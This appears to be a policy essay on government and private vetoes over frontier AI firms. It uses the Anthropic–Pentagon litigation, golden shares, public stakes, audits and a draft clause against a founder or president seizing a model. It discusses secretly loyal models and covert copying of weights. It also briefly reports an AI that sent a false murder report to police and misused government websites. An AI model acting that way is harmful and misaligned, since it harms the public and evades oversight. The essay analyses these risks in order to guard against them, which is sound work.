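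The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But it thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would stop Claude from performing tasks the contract allowed. It also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

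The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes that the government had to win under only one of the two statutes. Each gave Hegseth a separate route to the same result, so the stricter definition in one did not protect Anthropic from the other. But the September ruling is narrower than what Trump and Hegseth announced in February. It lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but it does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

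Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

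Michael said in a 20 November interview that Anthropic's models were "definitely supply chain risks" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield-management software. Those limits are much broader than the two Anthropic insisted on keeping in the negotiations, so he was either describing different terms or exaggerating.

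### What the refusal achieved

Anthropic held to its limits and survived, and investors valued it at almost $2 trillion when it listed its shares nine months later. It had told the California court that the full measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue, but Lin blocked most of them within a month, and the company had many customers outside government. If the Pentagon had also controlled a licence that Anthropic needed to sell any model, refusing would have cost it far more. In June, when export controls took two of its models offline, the company promised officials a continuing role in its releases, although it may have been willing to do that anyway.

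There is no public evidence that the refusal prevented any abuse. The Pentagon denied wanting to do what the restrictions prohibited, and other suppliers were available. The case is better evidence that a rich firm can bear the cost of refusing than that refusing protects the public.

The rulings also treat the methods of resistance Rozenshtein describes differently. Lin protected Anthropic's right to criticize the government, which is a political method. The D.C. Circuit let the Pentagon exclude the company partly because of how it trains Claude, which is a technical method. Unless the full court disagrees, a supplier that builds limits into a model risks losing defence work even if it is open about them.

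### Does an unelected firm have the right to refuse?

Voters can remove a president, but they have no say over Anthropic's founders. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects when a supplier the military depends on "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Commanders need to know that a system will work. If every important supplier added its own limits, company policy could override decisions that belong to Congress and the president. Insiders who wanted to escape legitimate supervision could also claim that their defiance defends democracy.

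This objection is strong against a firm that controls public decisions but much weaker against one that refuses to sell or to obey an unlawful order.

When a firm refuses to sell, the government can still buy elsewhere or build its own system. Thayer does not object to this, and Lin likewise wrote that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes. The refusal comes closer to a veto if nobody else can supply something the country urgently needs. Congress can deal with that case by passing a law that compels supply on stated conditions and lets a court review the order.

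A firm that refuses an unlawful order does not block any lawful policy, because winning an election does not entitle a government to break the law. This defence does not fully cover Anthropic, because the Pentagon asked only for lawful uses and part of Anthropic's argument was that some dangerous surveillance might be legal. Anthropic's position is easier to defend as a refusal to sell Claude for certain purposes, which is consistent with Amodei's repeated offers to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

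A firm would control public decisions if it kept supplying its model while deciding which military operations could go ahead. Michael's best evidence of such control is a meeting on 4 December 2025, at which he says Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the two limits. If so, he had good reason to object, because an officer under attack cannot wait for a company's permission.

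Lin treated the offer as a way to relax the limits, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in one operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes Amodei as saying that the exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making".

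A fixed limit that both sides know in advance gives the firm much less control than a phone call during an operation, because commanders can plan around the limit or choose another product. The Pentagon could reasonably have rejected both, but it could have done so by ending the contract, without telling its contractors to stop all business with Anthropic.

### What courts, legislatures and rivals can add

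A court can hear both sides and issue a binding order. The litigation in California exposed weaknesses in the Pentagon's claims about sabotage that Anthropic could not have exposed just by refusing. However, a court needs somebody to bring a case, and people under secret surveillance may not know they have one. The D.C. Circuit's April decision also suggests that judges will be most cautious during a war, when officials may ask for the most power.

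Legislatures can decide which uses are illegal and apply the same rule to every supplier, which answers much of the democratic objection. Forethought points out that only a Pentagon directive governs autonomous weapons in the United States, and that officials could rescind it at any time. It suggests adding rules to the defence and intelligence bills that Congress must pass every year. The rules might limit how many autonomous weapons one person can command, or require several people to authorize their use.

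Other proposals would give overseers the information that companies lack. Agencies would keep full logs of how they use AI, and software would report suspicious activity to a congressional committee or a specialist court. National security whistleblowers could speak to Congress, and congressional auditors would have more capacity to examine secret AI systems. These measures would help only if legislators wanted to use them. Forethought expects legislators to be more interested in oversight when the president's opponents control Congress, much as Madison relied on rivalry between the branches.

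Forethought also wants developers to design models for government use that obey the law as well as their instructions, or at least refuse to help with a coup. It acknowledges that nobody has settled which laws such a model should follow or how it should recognize a violation. The D.C. Circuit's ruling also means that a firm that builds in these limits voluntarily might be excluded as a supply chain risk. If Congress required the limits, suppliers would have a much stronger defence.

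One firm's refusal is more acceptable when the government has other suppliers, because the firm cannot then deprive an elected government of AI altogether. It is also less effective, because officials with an unlawful plan need only one supplier to agree. If each of three suppliers has an independent 0.3 chance of complying, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The suppliers' decisions may not be independent, however, since publicly punishing one can frighten the others. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment.

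Staff might be able to coordinate where their employers do not. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. Forethought proposes that AI researchers across the industry each pledge not to work on certain uses. The proposal is partly modeled on the Federation of American Scientists, which people who had worked on the atomic bomb helped found in 1945. If enough researchers joined, officials could no longer get around a refusal by switching suppliers. But the researchers would then have something close to the veto that Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking, so their case for using it would be much stronger against unlawful orders than against policies that a legislature had openly approved.

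## Forms of government veto compared

A government could gain a veto over a frontier AI firm by passing a law, holding a special share, taking an ordinary stake or making a settlement with the firm. Five questions help to predict whether a particular veto would hinder a seizure or assist one:

1. Does it only block acts, or can officials also use it to direct the firm?
2. Who could capture it?
3. Which acts does it cover?
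4. Must officials give reasons that a court can review?
5. Does it weaken a check that already exists?

### A statute that names the acts

A legislature could list a few acts that need an agency's consent, such as changing who appoints a firm's directors or giving someone unsupervised use of its strongest model. The agency would have to apply a published standard, decide by a deadline and give reasons, and the firm could appeal to a court. Officials who demanded something unrelated in exchange for consent would have trouble defending a refusal, which limits the leverage their discretion gives them. Whoever appoints and can dismiss the agency's head would be best placed to capture it.

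California is considering a different kind of statutory power, which would let state officials order the immediate shutdown of AI systems they consider dangerous. Governor Gavin Newsom released the proposal on 18 November 2026, among recommendations from four outside experts. The power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Shutdowns are usually protective, so it makes sense to let officials order them quickly. But unless the legislature defines "dangerous", the word could cover almost anything, and a governor could threaten a shutdown to win unrelated concessions.

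According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the experts also recommended a power to cap the use of AI to design its successors. They proposed this to reduce the risk of catastrophe, but it might also preserve a private check, because a firm that automates its research more slowly still depends on engineers who can refuse an order.

### The US Steel share

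A golden share gives its holder a veto over certain company decisions without a normal investor's stake. In 2025 the Trump administration required one before it let the Japanese company Nippon Steel buy US Steel. The government also gained the right to appoint one independent director, S&P Global reported.

The veto over U.S. Steel belongs to President Trump personally. The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’* explains that the company needs written consent from him or his representative while he is president. The power then passes to the Treasury and Commerce Departments, which also work for the president, as Newsio's *Trump now wields sweeping veto power over U.S. Steel* (2025) points out. In November 2025, Trump's *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* confirmed that he held the golden share. He named William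 Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, to exercise its powers for him.

The government's golden share in US Steel lets it veto changes to the company's name and headquarters and, until 2035, the closing, idling or sale of most of its plants. Protection for Granite City Works in Illinois lasts only until 2027. The first test came in 2025, when US Steel told workers at Granite City that operations would stop in November, though it would keep paying them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned the chief executive, David Burritt, that the administration would not allow the shutdown, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in AIST's *Trump Uses ‘Golden Share’ to Halt U. S. Steel Granite City Shutdown* (2025). On 19 September the company reversed its decision and said it would supply the plant with steel slabs "indefinitely".

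People involved disagree about whether this was a veto. Trump reportedly used the power to stop the shutdown (Paoli, 2025, *Trump is already wielding his 'golden share' authority at U.S. Steel*). Burritt later denied that the president had vetoed anything and said the company had since restarted a furnace there because customers wanted more steel (CBS News, *CEO David Burritt says U.S. Steel "absolutely" still an American company*). In June 2026, Lutnick was asked whether the government had used the share or had any indirect influence on the company's decisions. He replied "A little bit", but indicated that officials had not needed to use the share. He described them as "in the mix" with the company, encouraging it to grow when it might otherwise make cuts (CBS News, *Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, talks U.S. Steel and "golden share"*).

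These accounts are compatible if Lutnick's warning changed the company's mind before anyone formally refused consent. In that case, the government kept a plant supplied with work by using its power to block a closure, which comes close to directing the company. The share covers closures, and the plant was already operating, so the veto let the government insist that the company keep operating it.

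A similar share in an AI firm might give its holder a veto over withdrawing models that the government uses. If one of these models secretly served the president, the president could then refuse to let engineers switch it off, without having to capture an agency first. A court could decide whether an act required the holder's consent, but it would have little else to review if the holder could refuse without giving reasons.

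US Steel is a single case, and saving jobs at a steel plant is a much smaller intervention than seizing a company. Nippon Steel also accepted the share in return for permission to complete the purchase, whereas an AI firm that already owns its business might resist. The case is still evidence that officials can influence a company through a special share without leaving a formal record of a veto.

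### Public stakes with and without votes

The Trump administration has taken direct stakes in more than a dozen companies, using laws such as the Defense Production Act, according to American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds*. In August 2025, Trump announced one of these, a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel, according to Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*.

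Altman has suggested giving the government 5% of OpenAI through a fund that could pay investment returns directly to Americans. The plan is preliminary and would probably need approval from Congress, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*. Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake*, notes that Altman's earlier suggestions of public ownership did not include board positions.

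A stake without votes or board seats cannot block anything. Even if the 5% carried votes, it would not let the government choose any of OpenAI's directors, since the foundation appoints all of them. The stake would, however, give officials a new reason to hesitate before ordering a firm to halt a model, because the government would share the loss. If a firm is worth $1 trillion and halting its best model would cut that value by 10%, a government that owned 5% would lose $5 billion, and one that owned half would lose $50 billion.

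Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) makes this objection using Norway, whose sovereign wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies. The essay argues that the stakes did not make the companies greener, and that dependence on them discouraged the government from acting on climate change. Norway also taxes and produces oil, so the government may have had other reasons for not acting. But the argument about incentives does not depend on Norway, and it applies equally to voting and non-voting stakes.

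Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a much larger stake. His bill would give the government 50% of every "systemically important" AI company, from developers to chipmakers (Wu 2026, *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*), with full voting rights and board seats (Better Than Random, *Wind of change*). At a company where every share has one vote, the government could then block any proposal that needs a majority. It would need only one more vote to pass such proposals alone, which would give it the power to direct the company.

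The effect at Anthropic would depend on whether the bill overrode the company's existing structure. The founders' special share always carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, so half of the other votes would give the government only about 25% of the total. The founders could still elect three directors, and the trust would still choose four. The government would have to displace both to control the board, and the bill might then replace two private checks with whichever office chose the public directors.

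Public directors who held a minority of board seats would have less power, but they would hear what the executives told the board. They could help by reporting a planned seizure to a legislature or a court. But if they answered to a president who wanted a model for himself, they could tell him which colleagues were likely to object.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, claims that government ownership of transformative technology companies "reliably produces stagnation, cronyism, and competitive decline". This is a sweeping claim about very different companies and countries. Cronyism matters most for vetoes, because an official who benefits politically from a firm's success may protect its executives when directors or other regulators try to restrain them. Taxes or non-voting shares could provide most of the economic benefit of public ownership while leaving safety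 decisions to a body that does not depend on the income.

### The attorneys general and OpenAI

OpenAI's 2025 reorganization gave the attorneys general of California and Delaware an opportunity to set conditions. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in the state, and Delaware's supervises the assets of charities incorporated there. Either could have challenged the plan in court. Both agreed not to object after OpenAI accepted terms that included the foundation's power over directors and its safety committee's power to halt a release.

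Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, said in an October 2025 statement that directors of the business may consider only OpenAI's mission in safety and security decisions. The company must also give her advance notice of significant changes to its governance, which gives her time to go to court before a change takes effect. OpenAI does not need her approval for each model, so she is not a veto player over releases.

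In both this bargain and the one between Anthropic and the Commerce Department in June 2026, officials used the prospect of a block to obtain commitments. But the attorneys general asked for terms connected to the charity's purpose and published them. They also strengthened a private check, because the power to halt went to a committee of the foundation rather than to the officials.

Each state's voters elect its attorney general, so the president cannot dismiss either one. This makes them more independent of Washington than a federal agency is, but a large local employer might influence them through campaign money or the threat of moving jobs out of state. They have shown some willingness to confront OpenAI. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over cyberattacks by its agents, Jefferson Public Radio reported.

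However, enforcing these conditions in court is slow, and they apply to OpenAI because it began as a charity. The two officials would have no similar basis for imposing conditions on a firm that had always been a normal business.

### Outside audits

An audit gives other bodies information, but it can stop a firm from acting only if the law requires a favourable result first. California adopted two laws on AI auditing in 2026. Senate Bill 813 sets up a framework for independent organizations that verify the safety of AI systems, and Assembly Bill 1405 creates a public registry of auditors with standards for their independence. Newsom's experts would go further by making independent testing mandatory at every stage of a model's development. They also want the state to license auditors and revoke the licences of those that lose their independence or technical skill.

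An auditor that depends on a firm for work has a reason to be lenient. Rif Saurous, who works at the non-profit evaluator METR, told California's senate that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI laboratories. Experts therefore suggested that the state consider assigning evaluations itself.

State assignment stops the firm from choosing its own auditor, but an official who could pick any auditor might also choose a friendly one. A random draw would be safer. Suppose three of ten licensed auditors would hide a seizure. An insider who could choose would pick one of those three every time. A random draw would have a 0.3 chance of selecting one, and the chance that two auditors drawn at random would both be corrupt is 3/10 × 2/9, or about 0.07.

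The experts also recommended extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, and shortening the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. These measures would help staff and outside bodies notice a seizure while giving officials little new power over the firm. An auditor could still harm the firm by copying a model during a test, so auditors need the same supervision as government inspectors. A board might also rely on a clean audit and stop asking its own questions.

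### The European Commission's power to restrict models

Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 has given the European Commission, the EU's executive, powers over general-purpose models. If an evaluation raises a serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the company that makes the model to reduce that risk. It can also ask a company to restrict a model on the European market, withdraw it or recall it. A company that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

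The Commission must give reasons for its decisions, and a company can challenge them in the EU's courts. The American president does not appoint its members, so it is more independent of Washington than any federal agency. A president might still influence it through trade or defence, and European governments have their own reasons to want access to frontier models. The Commission's power to require changes to a model goes beyond a veto and lets it direct a company to some extent, but the changes must address a risk or a breach of the Act.

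The Commission can do little to stop an American founder or president who wants a model for private use, because a firm that withdrew from the European market would still have the model on its own computers. Losing European sales might persuade the firm's investors to intervene, but only after someone in Europe had discovered the problem.

### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

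On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight:

1. Controls that monitor what models can do and stop them from breaking into other systems.
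2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

The Accord does not provide a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports that the Accord has no penalties and does not require companies to publish audit results. The signatories accepted only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

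The companies later accepted deadlines at a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, and committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date.

None of this gives a government body a veto. The Accord may still strengthen a private check, because executives would find it harder to mislead a board committee that receives an auditor's reports directly. But the company chooses the auditor, and executives who broke their promise by ignoring a report would not be acting illegally.

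Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its vice chairs are Emil Michael; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer protection agency.

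Trump's announcement did not say what authority the Force would have, and El Cronista found no role for it in enforcing the Accord. The Force had to report within 120 days and propose improvements within the government's existing powers, according to Infostart's *Donald Trump megint lépett egy váratlant MI-ügyben* (2026). The 120 days began when the Force adopted its charter on 15 October (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026), so they end in mid-February 2027. The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting (NDTV, *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*).

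The Force nevertheless began to issue instructions. Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false report of a murder to the Philadelphia police and misused government websites. The Force responded that companies must report such incidents and repair the harm, and called this "not optional". Its statement specified no penalty, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. Two days after the first meeting, Clayton told an interviewer that people want to know "the government is the cop on the beat". MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) adds that the Force was considering mandatory reporting, which suggests that no general federal duty to report existed yet.

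Requiring firms to report when their products break into other people's systems is reasonable, and the information might reveal a seizure in progress. The Force is not a veto player, because a company does not need its consent to do anything, but its members hold powers under other laws. Clayton said the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Michael, who had defended export controls as a way to keep laboratories in line, is responsible for the reporting system.

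The Justice Department has set up its own task force to coordinate AI cases and serve as the department's main contact with Clayton's group. On request, prosecutors must notify the task force before they seek charges or settle a case involving AI (Bracewell, *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026). This could stop different offices from making conflicting demands on a company, but it also makes it easier for the White House to learn about cases early and influence them. A firm that deals with the Commerce Department, the Pentagon and federal prosecutors may therefore face pressure from a single source, even though three separate institutions have to act.

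The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) expects Clayton to encourage the companies to form a self-regulatory body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. It recommends giving other groups a role, because few people would trust six companies to define safety for themselves. Such a body would become a veto player only if members could not act without its approval. Otherwise it would mostly spread information and embarrass companies that ignored its standards.

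### How the forms compare

The table describes the stronger versions of each form. "Officials" in the last column includes the president.

| Form | Block or direct? | Who could capture it? | Acts covered | Reasons and court review | Effect on existing checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute naming acts | Blocks | Whoever can dismiss the agency's head | A short list | Yes, if the statute requires them | Small, if directors can still dismiss executives alone |
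| Special share on the US Steel model | Blocks, and can direct through threats | President, who already holds it | Major company decisions | Little for a court to review | Weakens the firm's power to refuse officials |
| Stake without votes | Neither | Nobody gains a veto to capture | None | Not applicable | May make regulators reluctant to act |
| Large stake with board seats | Can direct | Whoever chooses the public directors | Anything the board decides | Ordinary company law | May displace founders and trust |
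| Attorneys general's conditions | Blocks through the courts | State officials' donors or allies | OpenAI's governance and safety duties | Yes, when they sue | Strengthens the foundation |
| Mandatory audits | Neither by themselves | Whoever chooses the auditor | Inspection of models and controls | Depends on the law | Informs boards, but may make them complacent |
| European Commission's powers | Blocks, with some direction | European officials under political pressure | Models on the European market | Yes | Small inside an American firm |
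| Accord and Force | Neither formally, though the Force can add pressure | Firms for the Accord, president for the Force | No act needs consent | No general procedure | May help board committees but gives officials more leverage |

The statute does best on paper because legislators can choose good answers to all five questions when they draft it. This comparison is partly unfair, since the statute is still a design, while the US Steel share and the Force show how people behave. Legislators under pressure might add broad exceptions or let the president appoint the agency's head. A carefully drafted share could also do better than US Steel's, for example if an independent body held it and had to publish its reasons.

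The comparison supports particular features more than it supports any one type of law. A public body is more useful if it covers few acts, can be reviewed by a court and does not answer to the same person as the officials it should restrain. The attorneys general's conditions are the best existing example, but they cannot stop someone quickly.

### A draft clause

A short clause could combine a private veto with a public one and keep the right to act quickly:

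1. Nobody may transfer control over the firm's strongest models without written consent from both the trust and a public commission.
2. Either body may halt a transfer for up to seven days if it gives written reasons.
3. Only a court may extend a halt or allow another on the same facts.

Control here means the ability to copy a model's weights, retrain it, or use it without the safeguards and records that apply to other users. A halt would stop the transfer and suspend the recipient's use of the model, but ordinary customers would keep their access. Because the commission could not threaten most of the firm's income, it would have little to trade for favours.

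The directors could still dismiss an executive without the commission's consent, so the commission could not keep a usurper in office. At OpenAI, the foundation would play the role of the trust, but it would offer weaker protection because some of its directors also sit on the company's board.

The commission might have five members with fixed terms, chosen by a state's governor, legislature and attorney general. A federal commission would be easier for a president to capture. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not protect the bureau's single director from dismissal at will. The ruling did not extend to multi-member commissions, but a president could still challenge their independence.

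Suppose first that a founder wants a private copy of the strongest model and has persuaded the board to allow it. The founder would also need approval from the trust and the commission. The commission would be harder to win over than the trust, because the founder's influence over salaries and shares would not extend to it. The clause works well here unless the commission believes a false story about why the founder needs the copy.

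Suppose a president demands the model for a few loyal staff. Directors could reply that the law forbids them to hand it over on their own authority, which may be easier than saying they don't trust him. The president could still threaten the trustees with prosecution, and might persuade the commission that an emergency justified the transfer.

The founder and the president are the most dangerous combination. The founder can offer technical knowledge and the board's support, and the president can offer protection from prosecutors. The table uses invented chances of obtaining each body's improper consent. If the bodies decide independently, multiplying these chances gives the chance that the transfer goes through.

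| Usurper | Board | Trust | Commission | Without the clause (board only) | With the clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.015 |
| President | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| Both together | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.192 |

The clause cuts the founder's chance of success by a factor of 33, the president's by about 8 and the alliance's by about 4. It helps least against the alliance because its two members influence different bodies. These figures apply only to a usurper who asks permission, and one who expected a refusal might transfer the model secretly.

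The halt matters in that case only if someone notices the secret transfer. If an honest trust has a 50% chance of noticing it and an honest commission has a 30% chance, at least one of them could order a halt about 53% of the time against the founder and about 34% of the time against the alliance. The second figure is lower because each body is more likely to side with the alliance. Automatic records of who copies or retrains a model, sent to both bodies, would raise these chances more than a longer halt would.

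The courts could also fail. A judge who knew little about AI might refuse to extend a justified halt, or a usurper might finish copying the model before the order arrived. A court order would not stop a president who ignored it and had people willing to ignore it too.

#### What it would cost

If the trust and the commission each had 20 days to decide and worked at the same time, a legitimate transfer would take up to 20 days longer. If each wrongly refused 5% of legitimate transfers, independently of the other, about 10% would fail. A mistaken halt would add a week, or more if a court extended it. The firm would also have to pay for secure facilities where the commission's staff could examine a request.

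These delays could be serious if a government needed a model to respond to an attack. But officials could use the model immediately with the normal safeguards and records in place, since that would not count as a transfer. Only a request for a private copy or for fewer safeguards would have to wait.

The clause needs a rule for what happens when the commission misses its deadline. Refusal is the safer default, because if silence counted as consent, a usurper could win approval by keeping seats vacant so that the commission could not meet. A slow or understaffed commission could block every transfer under this default, so the clause should also include a right to ask a court to decide after the deadline.

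#### Who could enact it

A state could pass the clause without the president's approval, but a president might claim that federal emergency powers override it. A federal statute would be stronger against a president, who could veto it for that reason. Wiblin points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Congress would then need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override the veto. After the November 2026 elections, Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives. Even if all of them voted for the clause, it would need 11 more senators and up to 40 more representatives.

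Wiblin thinks that whistleblower protections, incident reports to Congress and shutdown powers might attract such majorities, and that legislators could add other rules to must-pass bills. A firm could also write the clause into its charter and agree with a state attorney general not to remove it. This would bind the founders sooner than an act of Congress would, but it would give directors a weaker defense against a federal order.

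#### What it cannot stop

The clause does not stop a founder who already controls a model's training from making it secretly loyal, because the founder can do this without transferring anything. It also does not cover copies that officials received before it took effect, or models from a firm in another country. If one American firm refused a president's request, the president could ask another, so the clause would have to apply to every firm with a comparable model.

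Adding up everything a person or group has received over the past year would catch someone who obtained weaker safeguards one month and the right to retrain a model the next, but not a usurper who split the requests among allies with no known connection.
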